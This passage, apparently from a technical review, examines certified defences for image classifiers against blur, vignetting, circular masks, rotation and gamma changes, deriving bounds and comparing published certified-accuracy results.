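*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) lists zoom blur and pixelation as non-resolvable and describes defocus blur as having no closed-form expression. The usual model of defocus, a disc of equal weights, has a simple formula, so the obstacle is the disc's shape. Because of that shape, a certificate for Gaussian blur also does not cover an out-of-focus lens. A disc and a Gaussian of equal variance place 29% of their weight differently (calculated here), far more than any of the grid errors above at $\sigma=1$.

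### Gradual vignettes

If a vignette's darkening factor at distance $r$ from the centre has the form $e^{-a\,g(r)}$, with a fixed profile $g$ and an adjustable strength $a$, then

$$e^{-a\,g(r)}\cdot e^{-b\,g(r)}=e^{-(a+b)\,g(r)},$$

and vignetting is as additive as a brightness shift.

The model in Tian and colleagues does not have this form. Its cosine-fourth factor is $1/(1+(r/f)^2)^2$, and the attacker tunes the focal length $f$. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the values of $1/f^2$ in two successive vignettes, the product of the terms inside the squares is

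$$(1+ar^2)(1+br^2)=1+(a+b)r^2+ab\,r^4.$$

No single focal length produces the $r^4$ term. The model's linear factor fails in the same way, because the product $(1-\alpha r)(1-\beta r)$ contains an $r^2$ term. The tilt factor also fails in this way.

The mismatch looks small. If a vignette that leaves 56% of the light in the corners is applied twice, the single cosine-fourth vignette that matches the result at the centre and in the corners is too dark in between, by at most 2.6% of the original light. On a uniform grey image with pixel value 0.5, this still gives a composition error of about 4 in $\ell_2$ (calculated here), eight times the usual radius of 0.5.

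A change of parameter removes the problem for a known lens. Hold $f$ fixed and vary the exponent, so that the factor is

$$\cos^{4a}\beta=e^{-a\cdot4\ln(1/\cos\beta)},$$

with $\beta$ the angle from the lens axis. This family is additive in $a$. It contains the natural vignette at $a=1$ and the fully corrected picture at $a=0$, and values in between describe a partial correction. The camera's nonlinear curve, which raises each value to the power $1/2.2$, only divides $a$ by 2.2. The Gaussian certificate for brightness would then apply with $a$ in place of $b$. For $a\ge0$ the vignette only darkens, so clipping does not interfere and rounding is the only remaining error. Such a certificate would suit a manufacturer who knows the lens but not how well the software has corrected for it. It would not cover an attacker who can choose $f$.

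### Circular masks

Blacking out everything beyond radius $r_1$ and then everything beyond $r_2$ leaves the smaller circle:

$$\phi(\phi(x,r_1),r_2)=\phi(x,\min(r_1,r_2)).$$

Applying two masks in succession has the same effect as applying only the one with the smaller radius, so the equation holds. But after a mask with a radius of 50 pixels, masks of 60, 70 and 80 pixels all give the same picture. The function $\gamma_{r_1}(r_2)=\min(r_1,r_2)$ is therefore not injective, and it is flat for every $r_2$ above $r_1$, so it violates both conditions in *TSS*.

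Hao and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that some combined parameter exist, and masks satisfy it. Their theorem adds a condition on the derivatives of that parameter, and masks fail it. They also say that the condition holds whenever two applications can be swapped without changing the result. That cannot be true in general, because masks can be swapped in this way and still fail the condition.

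A weaker guarantee survives, and it is easy to derive. Let the smoothing program draw random radii, and let $q$ be the probability that a draw is larger than the attacker's radius $r$. Draws smaller than $r$ produce exactly the same picture before and after the attack, so their votes do not change. All the larger draws now produce one picture, $\phi(x,r)$, and in the worst case every one of those votes moves from the leading label A to the runner-up B. If their shares on the original were $p_A$ and $p_B$, label A is safe when

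$$p_A-q>p_B+q,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q<\frac{p_A-p_B}{2}.$$

Even with unanimous votes, $q$ must be below one half, so the certificate works only if most of the random masks are tighter than the attacker's. If the random masks' radii are uniform between 0 and 112 pixels, with $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the certificate covers attacker's masks down to a radius of about 57 pixels.

Smoothing is a poor choice here anyway, because a simpler method needs no random samples. A program that always applies a 57-pixel mask first receives the same picture whatever larger mask the attacker used, so its label cannot change. A robust classifier loses nothing by discarding the rest of the picture. Its label must be the same for every radius from 57 pixels up, so it must match the label at 57, where everything beyond that radius is already black.

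### Working back from the received picture

The same trick would need more care with blur, because the program can add blur but doesn't know how much the received picture already has. Blur strengths also cannot be negative, which weakens some guarantees even when the composition rule holds exactly.

Certificates can be used to answer two questions. A researcher with a sharp picture can ask how far someone could blur it before the label changes. A camera operator who receives a blurred picture wants to know whether the sharp original, which nobody has, would have got the same label. Fischer and colleagues distinguish similar guarantees, calling a score computed in advance on a test set "distributional" and a certificate for the input received "individual".

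For pixel noise, the two questions have the same answer because a large enough ball around the received picture contains the original. The same holds for composable transformations as Fischer and colleagues define them, because the parameters can be any real numbers and each change can be undone by its opposite. A Gaussian blur can't be undone by another Gaussian blur. Hao and colleagues nevertheless give Gaussian blur as an example for a formula based on two-sided Gaussian noise, which would make the blur strength negative in half the draws.

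Li and colleagues use exponential noise, which is never negative. With a mean of 10, as in their ImageNet experiments, the label of a sharp picture is safe against every blur with

$$\alpha<-10\ln(1-p_A+p_B).$$

With $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$ this reaches 39.1, a blur with a standard deviation of more than six pixels.

Now start from the received picture, blurred by an unknown $\alpha$. The random blur only adds to what is already there, so the votes reveal nothing about total strengths between 0 and $\alpha$, but the votes on the sharp original would include them, with probability $1-e^{-\alpha/10}$. In the worst case every one of those unseen votes goes to B. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are now the shares measured on the received picture, the same label is guaranteed for the original only when

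$$e^{-\alpha/10}p_A>1-e^{-\alpha/10}+e^{-\alpha/10}p_B,$$

which rearranges to

$$\alpha<10\ln(1+p_A-p_B).$$

Since $p_A-p_B$ is at most 1, this cannot exceed $10\ln2$, about 6.9, however confident the classifier is (calculated here). The corresponding standard deviation is 2.6 pixels.

The limit is the median of the noise, as it would be for any other one-sided noise. If at least half of the strengths the original would receive lie below $\alpha$, the unseen votes at those strengths could decide the result on their own. The same obstacle arises with masks.

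The choice of noise therefore depends on the question. Li and colleagues compared noise distributions of equal variance for blur and found that, for pictures that start sharp, exponential noise certified the largest blur strengths on average. The next table, calculated here from their formulas and the argument above, compares exponential and uniform noise, both with a standard deviation of 10, for $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$.

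| Noise on the blur strength | Largest certified $\alpha$ from the sharp picture | From the received picture |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 10 | 39.1 | 6.8 |
| Uniform, 0 to 34.6 | 17.0 | 17.0 |

Uniform noise would be better for the camera operator if the classifier stayed equally confident. That is doubtful, because the uniform draws have a mean of 17.3, so they blur the picture more on average.

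Raising the mean of the exponential noise has the same drawback. Working back from a blur of 36, the largest strength in the ImageNet test of *TSS*, would require a mean above 52. In that test, raising the mean from 10 to 20 already lowered accuracy on sharp pictures from 59.2% to 53.2%.

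## Blur and circular vignettes as preprocessing for rotation certificates

Defenders also use blur and circular masks. To certify a classifier against rotation, Fischer and colleagues blur every picture and black out everything outside a circle before passing the picture to the network. Li and colleagues also use a circular mask. The attacker in this setting only rotates the picture. Rotation breaks the composition rule, so the defender blurs and masks the picture to remove most of the resulting error.

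### Why two rotations differ from one

In geometry, rotating by 15° twice is the same as rotating by 30° once. On a grid of pixels the results differ slightly, as Li and colleagues show with a pair of example pictures. After a rotation, most pixels take their value from a point between the original pixels. Bilinear interpolation, a common way to fill in that value, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, so rotating in two steps averages the pixels twice instead of once.

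A sideways shift of the row 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 has the same effect. Shifting it by half a pixel averages neighboring values, so every new value is 0.5, and a second half-pixel shift leaves the row at 0.5. A single shift by one whole pixel needs no averaging, so the values still alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. Away from the ends, they are alternately 0.3 above and 0.3 below the values produced by the two half-pixel shifts.

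Rotating a square picture by 30° also pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves empty areas, which the software usually fills with black. Rotating it back by 30° does not restore the lost corners.

Write $T_\beta$ for a rotation by $\beta$ including interpolation. The interpolation error is

$$\epsilon(\beta,\gamma,x)=T_\beta(T_\gamma(x))-T_{\beta+\gamma}(x),$$

and $E$ is an upper limit on its size, so that $\|\epsilon(\beta,\gamma,x)\|_2\le E$.

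Fischer and colleagues tested what happens when the composition error is ignored. They smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier over random angles, calculated the radius that would hold if rotations composed exactly, and searched within it. They found an angle that changed the label for 14 of 30 pictures. Retraining with a circular vignette reduced this to 10, but the median radius also fell, from 19° to 11°, so the second search covered smaller angles. When they replaced each pair of rotations with a single rotation by the sum, they found no failures, which indicates that the composition error caused the earlier ones.

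### One layer of noise inside another

The repair uses two kinds of noise. Suppose an attacker has rotated $x$ by $\gamma$. The outer layer rotates the received picture by many random angles $\beta$, drawn from a normal distribution, and passes each result to an inner classifier $h_E$. The inner classifier is itself smoothed with Gaussian pixel noise, as in Cohen and colleagues. If its certified radius is at least $E$, then

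$$h_E(T_\beta(T_\gamma(x)))=h_E(T_{\beta+\gamma}(x)),$$

because the two pictures are no more than $E$ apart. The pixels still violate the composition rule, but the labels now obey it, and the outer votes depend only on the labels. The Gaussian certificate then applies to the angle. The label is safe for every rotation smaller than the radius $R$ in the formula of Cohen and colleagues, where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the random angles and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares across those angles.

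Finding an $E$ that holds for every possible $\beta$ would take a lot of computation, so Fischer and colleagues accept one that fails for a small share $\rho$ of the random angles, typically 0.1%. To account for these failures, they subtract $\rho$ from $p_A$ and add it to $p_B$.

Both layers need near-unanimous votes. In one ImageNet setting, $E$ is 1.20 and the pixel noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The inner radius reaches 1.20 only if at least 99.2% of the noisy copies get the same label, since $\Phi(1.20/0.5)=0.992$. The outer layer uses 50 random angles with a standard deviation of 30°. With so few angles, the statistical bound lets the certificate reach 30° only if at most one angle yields a different label. The program classifies at least 125,000 altered copies of each picture, which takes about 100 seconds.

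A smaller $E$ would allow weaker pixel noise, and a network labels less noisy pictures more accurately, so it is worth losing some image content to reduce $E$.

### Guarantees for a data set and for a received picture

What the certificate promises depends on how the researchers find $E$. Fischer and colleagues try three ways.

| Where $E$ comes from | What the guarantee covers | Certified for rotation |
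|---|---|---|
| A sample of training pictures | A new picture, with probability $q_E$ | MNIST 85%, Restricted ImageNet 50%, both to 30° |
| Each original test picture | Expected accuracy on similar pictures | MNIST 90%, CIFAR-10 22%, both to 30° |
| All originals that could have produced the received picture | The received picture itself | MNIST 81%, to 10° |

MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and Restricted ImageNet has only ten classes. The first two rows give distributional guarantees, which describe performance over pictures like those in the data set. With the first method, a program can also certify a new picture as it arrives, but only if the picture is among the share $q_E$ whose error stays below $E$. The third method gives an individual guarantee without that condition.

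Raising $E$ covers more pictures but demands more of the inner classifier. On full ImageNet, $E=0.95$ covers 75% of pictures and certifies 12% for rotations up to 30°, whereas $E=1.35$ covers 99% and certifies only 6%. For all the ImageNet figures, including those for the ten-class version, the team used the largest error among ten random attack angles, because bounding the error over the whole range of angles took too long on large pictures. As Li and colleagues point out, the resulting certificates hold only against a random attack of that kind.

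Bicubic interpolation, which uses more neighbouring pixels, roughly doubles the $E$ needed to cover 99% of pictures, to 1.10 on CIFAR-10 and 2.50 on ImageNet.

### Reconstructing the possible originals

For an individual guarantee, the program receives only the picture $x'=T_\gamma(x)$ and the range in which $\gamma$ lies, not $x$ or $\gamma$ itself. Rotating $x'$ back by $\gamma$ does not return $x$, so showing that the label of $x'$ is stable under further rotation is not enough. The program must therefore bound the error without access to $x$.

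It does so by computing an interval for every pixel of the original. Suppose a received value of 0.9 is 80% one original pixel $p$ and 20% its neighbours. The neighbours' average lies somewhere between 0 and 1, so

$$\frac{0.9-0.2}{0.8}\le p\le\frac{0.9}{0.8},$$

and since no pixel exceeds 1, $p$ lies between 0.875 and 1. In practice the weights are uncertain as well, because the angle is, so the program takes an interval wide enough for every angle in the range. It then intersects the intervals that different received pixels imply for the same original pixel. The new intervals replace the crude assumption that each neighbour lies between 0 and 1, and the calculation runs again, ten times in the experiments. If some pixel's interval comes out empty for a narrow slice of angles, no original could have produced $x'$ at those angles, and the program discards the slice.

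Fischer and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°. The smoothed classifier labelled 82% of them correctly, and for 81% the program proved that the original would have got the same label. For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, the figures were 75% and 59%.

The method fails on ImageNet. Some pixels keep wide intervals, and the estimates of $E$ are around 40, while the inner layer can handle about 2. A person can still easily recognize the reconstructed picture, so the failure may be due more to loose intervals than to a real loss of information.

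Clipping can make a reconstruction impossible even for a transformation that composes. In a test on sound, the same team changed the volume of 100 recordings, which in exact arithmetic is multiplication. The error was at most 0.0055 for 92 of them but far larger for the rest, because loud passages had been cut off at the maximum value and their original levels could not be recovered. An overexposed sky in a photograph loses information in the same way.

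### What the circle and the blur remove

Preprocessing leaves the proof intact as long as the program treats every picture the same way, because the blur and the mask then simply become the first step of the inner classifier. Both are linear operations. If $P$ is the two together, then

$$P(T_\beta(T_\gamma(x)))-P(T_{\beta+\gamma}(x))=P(\epsilon(\beta,\gamma,x)),$$

so the pixel noise has to absorb only the part of the error that survives blurring and masking.

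The circular vignette removes the image's corners. A disc covers the same region at every angle, so the pixels inside it take their values only from inside it, apart from a small effect of interpolation at the rim. For sideways shifts, which would move the disc, Fischer and colleagues use a rectangular mask.

The blur reduces interpolation error. Interpolation averages neighbouring pixels, which hardly changes a smooth gradient, so the error is mostly at edges and in fine texture. In the striped row, the error alternates between +0.3 and −0.3, and the kernel (¼, ½, ¼) reduces it to zero but also erases the stripes.

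On ImageNet and MNIST, the blur has a nominal standard deviation of 2 pixels but a window only 5 pixels wide. Its weights along each axis are about 0.15, 0.22, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.15, which is closer to a box than to a true Gaussian. This kernel would badly fail the composition rule if blur were the attack being certified, but as preprocessing it doesn't need to compose with anything because its strength never changes.

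To measure what each step contributes, the team removed them in turn and recorded the largest error they observed.

| Preprocessing | Largest error, MNIST | Largest error, CIFAR-10 | Largest error, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.51 | 18.17 | 75.69 |
| Blur only | 0.36 | 6.08 | 70.66 |
| Circle only | 2.47 | 2.66 | 9.25 |
| Circle and blur | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

The circular vignette makes no difference on MNIST when the images are also blurred, because their corners are already black. It matters most on ImageNet, where lost corners leave large patches of the picture missing and blur alone reduces the error only from 75.69 to 70.66. Once the vignette has removed the corners, blur cuts the remaining error by a factor of ten. On both colour data sets, either step alone leaves an error above 2. These errors are maxima over samples, not proven bounds, so the team chose values of $E$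 somewhat above them.

The individual guarantee needs the circular vignette even on MNIST. The program can't assume that the original's corners were black, so it must let any pixel that rotates in from outside take any value from 0 to 1. Without the blur, the share of pictures certified drops to 0.11. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because the figure already appears in the *Supplementary Material for Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, published with the conference version, and the authors later fixed a bug that changed the main results, including the 81%. They may not have rerun the test without blur.

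### The same circle in other methods

How much a vignette helps depends on the method of proof. DeepG, a 2019 method that Baader and Vechev helped develop, computes linear bounds on each pixel of the rotated picture and carries them through the network. Fischer and colleagues added a vignette to DeepG and counted how many of 100 pictures it could verify.

| Network | Labelled correctly | Verified by DeepG | Verified with vignette |
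|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98 | 86 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74 | 65 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained with vignette | 78 | 63 | 23 |

DeepG never rotates a picture twice, so it has no composition error for the circle to remove. This explains why the vignette does not help, but the paper does not explain why it does so much harm. The constant pixels outside the circle should, if anything, tighten the bounds, and retraining made the result worse. Adding blur to DeepG would have required substantial changes, and blur had no effect in interval analysis, the simpler technique DeepG builds on.

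Li and colleagues also avoid the second rotation, but they still need the circular vignette. They test a series of angles and bound how much the image can change between consecutive angles. That bound would fail or become very loose if a corner pixel suddenly switched from scene to padding, so they black out every pixel whose distance from the centre is at least half the shorter side. They don't blur the image.

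The circle also makes their certificate independent of how the corners were filled. A program may pad them with black or reflections, while a tilted camera captures more of the real scene there. The classifier masks the corners in every case, so it receives the same picture. For changes of scale, Li and colleagues suggest masking everything that could fall outside the frame at the smallest permitted size. At a factor of 0.7, this leaves 49% of the area, and they acknowledge that the narrower view affects accuracy on clean pictures.

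Some newer verifiers handle the borders without a fixed mask. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) bounds each pixel's value directly as a camera turns or moves in front of a flat scene, and treats black padding as one option among several.

### What preprocessing costs

The circular vignette removes 21% of a square picture and nearly half of an uncropped 3:2 photograph. This matters little when the subject is in the middle, as it usually is in ImageNet, but a traffic sign may well be in a corner.

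Fischer and colleagues write that the blur does not strongly affect accuracy, and in their results accuracy stays within about a point for MNIST rotations and the ten-class version of ImageNet. On full ImageNet, however, blur lowers the base network's accuracy from 38% to 32%, a loss of about one correct answer in six, while the vignette does not lower it. On CIFAR-10, adding the vignette raised one network's accuracy from 34% to 56% and lowered another's from 75% to 70%, although both had trained on vignetted pictures.

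The preprocessing does not certify the classifier against blur or vignetting as attacks. The defender's blur is applied even to a picture that is already out of focus, so the network receives a blurrier image than it would from a sharp picture, and the rotation proof does not compare the two. A gradual vignette like the one in the attack by Tian and colleagues also darkens pixels inside the circle. The inner layer tolerates pixel changes up to $E$, but a rotation alone may already cause changes that large. The exception is a black mask that covers only pixels outside the defender's circle, because the program discards those pixels anyway.

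## Smoothing certificates for transformations that do not compose

The step-by-step method that Li and colleagues use for rotation also works for other transformations. It requires only that pixel values change continuously with the strength of the transformation, apart from a finite number of jumps. Lens vignettes and defocus blur meet that condition. Neither satisfies the composition rule, but the method doesn't need it because it never transforms a picture twice.

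### Small balls along the path

The program alters the picture at $N$ strengths $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ within the range $S$. At each strength it adds pixel noise and computes a certified $\ell_2$ radius, as Cohen and colleagues do. Suppose all $N$ altered pictures get the same label, and let $R$ be the smallest of their radii. That label then holds throughout $S$ if

$$\max_{\theta\in S}\ \min_{i}\ \|\phi(x,\theta)-\phi(x,\theta_i)\|_2<R.$$

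In other words, every picture the attacker can produce must lie inside the certified ball around a picture that the program has tested.

To bound the left side, Li and colleagues place a second, finer series of strengths between neighbouring samples and measure the pixel distances there. They then add an allowance for the strengths in between, based on the fastest rate at which the squared distance can change. For rotation on CIFAR-10, they use 556 angles with about 200 finer steps between each pair. Because the finer steps involve only image arithmetic, they have to certify the classifier on 556 rotated pictures instead of more than 100,000.

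A simple vignette doesn't even need the finer series. Take $\phi(x,s)=x(1-s\,r^2)$, where $r$ is the distance from the centre, scaled to be 1 at the corners. As $s$ grows, the picture moves along a straight line, so

$$\|\phi(x,s)-\phi(x,s')\|_2=|s-s'|\,\|x\,r^2\|_2.$$

For a uniform grey of 0.5 in a 224-by-224 colour picture, the mean of $r^4$ is 7/45, and the last factor is

$$0.5\times\sqrt{150{,}528\times\tfrac{7}{45}}\approx76.5.$$

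The picture therefore moves a distance of 38.3 as $s$ goes from 0 to 0.5, the value that halves the light in the corners. A ball of radius 0.5 covers a stretch of length 1, so 39 evenly spaced samples cover the whole range (all figures for this vignette are this report's own calculations). A white picture would need 77 samples. A typical photograph would need about as many as the grey picture, since its pixel values have a similar root mean square.

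All 39 darkened pictures must reach a radius of 0.5, so the network has to label nearly every noisy copy of each one correctly. The network of Cohen and colleagues did this for about half of clean ImageNet pictures. Vignetting makes the task harder because at $s=0.5$ the corners have half their contrast but the same noise. A centred subject loses much less contrast, and training on vignetted pictures should help.

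The certificate covers only images computed in exact arithmetic. Rounding to 8 bits when the file is saved can change the image by up to 0.76 in $\ell_2$, which is more than the radius of 0.5. A radius of 1 leaves 0.24 after rounding for the gaps between samples, and about 80 samples then cover every saved version of the grey picture in this range.

### The same method for defocus

Hao and colleagues list no defocus blur result for Li and colleagues, but the small-ball method can handle this blur. It needs a bound on how fast the picture changes as the blur disc grows, which a short calculation gives. Convolving a picture with the difference between two kernels produces a result whose $\ell_2$ size is at most the picture's $\ell_2$ size times the sum of the absolute differences between the kernels' weights. For discs of radius $\rho$ and $\rho+d\rho$, that sum is $4\,d\rho/\rho$. With reflected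 edges, the picture's average value cancels, which leaves an $\ell_2$ size of about 88 for a typical ImageNet picture.

A disc of radius 0.5 pixels fits inside one pixel and blurs nothing. From there to a radius of 5 pixels, the picture moves at most

$$88\times4\ln\frac{5}{0.5}\approx810,$$

so about 810 samples with certified radius 0.5 are enough (calculated here, for discs with area-weighted edges). Most pictures would need fewer, because the bound allows for the worst arrangement of detail.

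The classifier would probably keep certified accuracy against defocus low. A picture is certified only if the radius stays above 0.5 at every sampled strength, and the smoothed ImageNet classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested had an average radius well below that around defocused pictures.

A second parameter also multiplies the number of samples needed. If two parameters each moved the grey picture by 38.3 in perpendicular directions, the grid would need about 3,000 samples. The method therefore suits a lens fault with one unknown parameter much better than the four-parameter vignettes of Tian and colleagues.

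### What pixel noise costs in accuracy

Li and colleagues smooth over the strength of the transformation for brightness and Gaussian blur, but use pixel noise to certify small balls for rotation and scaling. Their ImageNet results, given as percentages in the table, show how much the pixel noise reduces accuracy.

| Change | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified | Accuracy under attack | Undefended network under attack |
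|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | strength | 72.2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Gaussian blur, $\alpha\le36$ | strength | 59.2 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Rotation, ±30° | small balls | 46.2 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling, ±30% | small balls | 50.8 | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

The undefended network labels 74.4% of clean pictures correctly. Under the scaling attack it still gets 49.8% right, while the network built to be certifiable gets 36.4%. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling is too weak an attack to outweigh the accuracy that the certifiable network loses to noise.

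The same could easily happen with gentle vignettes. The lens-like attack of Tian and colleagues rarely fooled ResNet50 on the competition pictures, so certifying a classifier against vignettes might well increase its actual mistakes. Certification would still suit someone who needs a proof for particular pictures, but it would be a poor way to raise accuracy.

### Gamma correction with one-sided noise

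Gamma exponents multiply, so one way to certify them is to draw $\log\gamma$ from a Gaussian. Muravev and Petiushko instead draw the exponent $\beta$ itself from a Rayleigh distribution, which takes only positive values. They set its median to 1, the exponent that changes nothing. The chance of drawing more than $z$ is then

$$\mathbb{P}(\beta>z)=2^{-z^2}.$$

An attacker's exponent $\gamma$ turns every draw $\beta$ into $\beta\gamma$. If the right label has a share of at least $p_A$ and all other labels share the rest, it survives for

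$$\sqrt{\log_2\frac{1}{p_A}}<\gamma<\sqrt{\log_2\frac{1}{1-p_A}}.$$

To derive the upper end, suppose the worst base classifier gives the right label only when the total exponent is below some threshold $t$. On the original picture it is right with probability $1-2^{-t^2}$, which must equal $p_A$. After the attack it is right with probability $1-2^{-t^2/\gamma^2}$, which stays above one half while $\gamma<t$. The upper end is therefore $t$, and solving $1-2^{-t^2}=p_A$ for $t$ gives the formula. With $p_A=0.99$, the certified range runs from 0.12 to 2.58.

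That range reaches further towards brightening (exponents below 1) than towards darkening. Gaussian noise on $\log\gamma$ with the same spread would certify exponents from 0.23 to 4.4 with the same votes (calculated here), so the better choice depends on whether brightening or darkening is expected. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Muravev and Petiushko found that Rayleigh noise worked best for certifying small exponents, but that smoothing barely changed the classifier's actual robustness. A network trained on gamma-corrected pictures did about as well without voting, so voting was useful mainly for the proof.

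Saving images as 8-bit files rounds their pixel values, so the exponents no longer multiply exactly. To handle this, the two authors use the two-layer method that Fischer and colleagues built for rotation. Their bound on the rounding error holds in 90% of cases, and they account for the remaining risk by subtracting about 0.11 from the vote share, given their stated confidence levels. Certifying exponents from 0.71 to 1.33 then takes a vote share of about 0.82 instead of 0.71 (calculated here), which many pictures should reach. The inner classifier must also withstand pixel noise, which is probably harder.

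The 90% is an average over both pictures and random exponents. For a photograph with deep shadows, where the gamma curve is steep, the error may exceed the bound on far more than a tenth of the exponents drawn. The guarantee therefore applies to the distribution of pictures as a whole and may not hold for a given picture.

### A network that imitates the blur

To certify defocus and zoom blur, Hao and colleagues train a second neural network to imitate the transformation. This surrogate has the form

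$$\tau(\theta,x)=H\big(F_1(\theta)+F_2(x)\big).$$

$F_2$ encodes the picture as a list of numbers, $F_1$ encodes the strength of the transformation, and $H$ turns the sum of the two encodings back into a picture. In practice $F_1$ is linear, $F_1(\theta)=A_1\theta+b_1$, so a stronger blur moves the encoded picture further in a fixed direction.

If encoding a blurred picture simply added $A_1\xi$ to the original's code, for a blur of strength $\xi$, two blurs would compose. The actual code $F_2(y_\xi)$ of the blurred picture $y_\xi$ departs from this. Hao and colleagues cover the difference by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_2$ to the code, besides the noise of standard deviation $\sigma_1$ on the blur strength. The certified radius is

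$$R=\frac{1}{2M^*}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

with

$$M^*=\sqrt{\sigma_1^{-2}+(D/\sigma_2)^2}.$$

Here $D$ is the fastest rate, over all blur strengths in the range, at which the mismatch $F_2(y_\xi)-A_1\xi$ changes as the blur grows.

When the blur composes, $D$ is zero and the formula reduces to Cohen and colleagues' formula. As the blur departs further from composing, $M^*$ grows and the certified range shrinks. Raising $\sigma_2$ counteracts this but gives the classifier more distorted pictures.

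The next table shows certified accuracy in per cent, with CIFAR-10 accuracy under a gradient attack in the last column. Rotational blur is the smear caused by a camera turning about its lens axis. Each transformation's range is in its own units, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Blur | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | below 0.5 | 93.9 | 44.6 | 14.2 | – |
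| Defocus | below 5 | 89.2 | 25.0 | 13.1 | 25.5 |
| Rotational | below 10 | 95.9 | 39.7 | 27.2 | 45.0 |

On CIFAR-10, an undefended network keeps 16.6% accuracy under the defocus attack and 33.1% under rotational blur, so the defence also helps in practice. Because the defence is general, it certifies less than a specialised method does. For rotation within 10° on CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues certify 65.6%, while Li and colleagues certify 70.6% with a method designed for rotation.

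### From the imitation to the real blur

The defender chooses the smoothing noise and can therefore use a surrogate for the blur, but the attacker or the lens applies the real blur. Hao and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's image is always within $\varepsilon$ of the real one in $\ell_2$, the certified radius for the real blur is at least $R(1-A\varepsilon)$, where $R$ is the radius for the surrogate and $A$ is a constant. They write that their accuracy figures include this correction, but they give no value for $A$ or $\varepsilon$.

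The proof also has a gap. It requires the real and imitated pictures to change at similar rates as the blur grows, but pictures that are close at each blur strength can still change at different rates.

The noise on the code allows a simpler correction, derived here. Suppose a change of size $\varepsilon$ in the picture moves its code by at most $\Lambda\varepsilon$. The label then survives a real blur of strength $\xi$ if

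$$M^*\|\xi\|+\frac{2\Lambda\varepsilon}{\sigma_2}<\frac12\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The factor of 2 arises because the surrogate has an error both at the attacker's strength and at strength zero, where it should return the original picture exactly.

This deduction can be large. With $\sigma_2=0.2$, $\Lambda=1$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the right side is 2.33. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a typical error of half a grey level per value gives $\varepsilon\approx0.11$ and uses up almost half the margin. An error of one grey level uses up more than nine tenths. The true $\Lambda$ could be larger or smaller, but the example shows how accurate the imitation has to be.

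The surrogate's largest error and $M^*$ are also hard to bound. Training minimizes the surrogate's average error, but the certificate needs the largest error on the picture being certified. $M^*$ depends on a maximum too, which is estimated by searching over strengths. If the search misses the peak, the certified range will be too wide.

The guarantee holds for the surrogate if $M^*$ is correct, but extending it to the real blur also requires a bound on the surrogate's error. No attack in the paper pushed accuracy below the certified figures, which is consistent with those figures but can't replace the missing bound.

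*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) also certifies changes to an encoded picture, but without smoothing. Its classifiers turn pictures and captions into vectors and choose the label whose caption vector is closest to the picture's. To represent softness, the method rotates the picture vector's component in the plane through the vectors for "a photo of gyoza" and "a soft photo of gyoza". A formula gives the exact angle at which another label becomes the closest. In one example, the label for a picture of gyoza changes to "dumplings" at 0.63 of the full range.

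The result is exact for movements of the vector, but those movements need not correspond to what a lens does. A real blur may move the vector out of the plane, so the certificate doesn't cover a stated blur radius.

### Numerical bounds for combined changes

Real photographs often have several faults at once, and even changes that compose exactly can be awkward to certify together. In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) replace the separate derivation for each combination with a numerical procedure. The procedure still requires the combination to be resolvable, and they name rotation as a change it can't handle.

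The procedure bounds how fast the vote share of the right label can fall as the change grows. Let $h$ be that share on the original picture, and follow a path $\beta(t)$ from no change at $t=0$ to the attacker's setting at $t=1$. The other labels together start with a share of $1-h$ and must reach one half before the label can change. If a share $q$ can grow no faster than $p(q)\,g(\beta)$ along the path, the label is safe when

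$$\int_0^1 g(\beta(t))\,dt<\int_{1-h}^{1/2}\frac{dq}{p(q)}.$$

For a brightness shift with Gaussian noise, this gives the familiar formula. For other combinations, the program estimates $p$ and $g$ from random draws. It ranks the draws by how quickly each becomes more likely as the change grows, then assumes that the worst possible classifier's votes fall on the top-ranked draws. The program does this calculation once and uses the result for every picture.

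Korzh and colleagues (ECAI 2024) report these certified accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent, and ran the competing methods themselves. Their settings included Gaussian noise with 1,000 copies per picture, as well as lognormal, Rayleigh and exponential noise.

| Change | Korzh and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Muravev and Petiushko | Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±0.4 | 69 | 68 | – | 67 |
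| Gaussian blur, 1 to 4 | 59 | 59 | – | 0 |
| Gamma, 1 to 2 | 66 | – | 54 | – |
| Gamma, 0.5 to 1 | 66 | – | 61 | – |
| Contrast 0.6 to 1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 62 | 59 | – | 62 |
| Gamma 0.8 to 1.4, contrast 0.6 to 2 | 62 | – | – | – |
| Brightness ±0.2, shift ±56 pixels | 46 | 2 | – | – |
| Contrast 0.8 to 1.2, shift ±25 pixels | 9 | – | – | – |
| Slight blur, brightness, contrast and shift together | 20 | – | – | – |

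The method's advantage is small for single changes, except gamma. Its new capability is certifying combinations, such as gamma with contrast, where 62% is a strong result. The figure for contrast with shifts is 9% because, according to the paper, so much random alteration often leaves the right label with less than half the votes, and the method then cannot certify anything.

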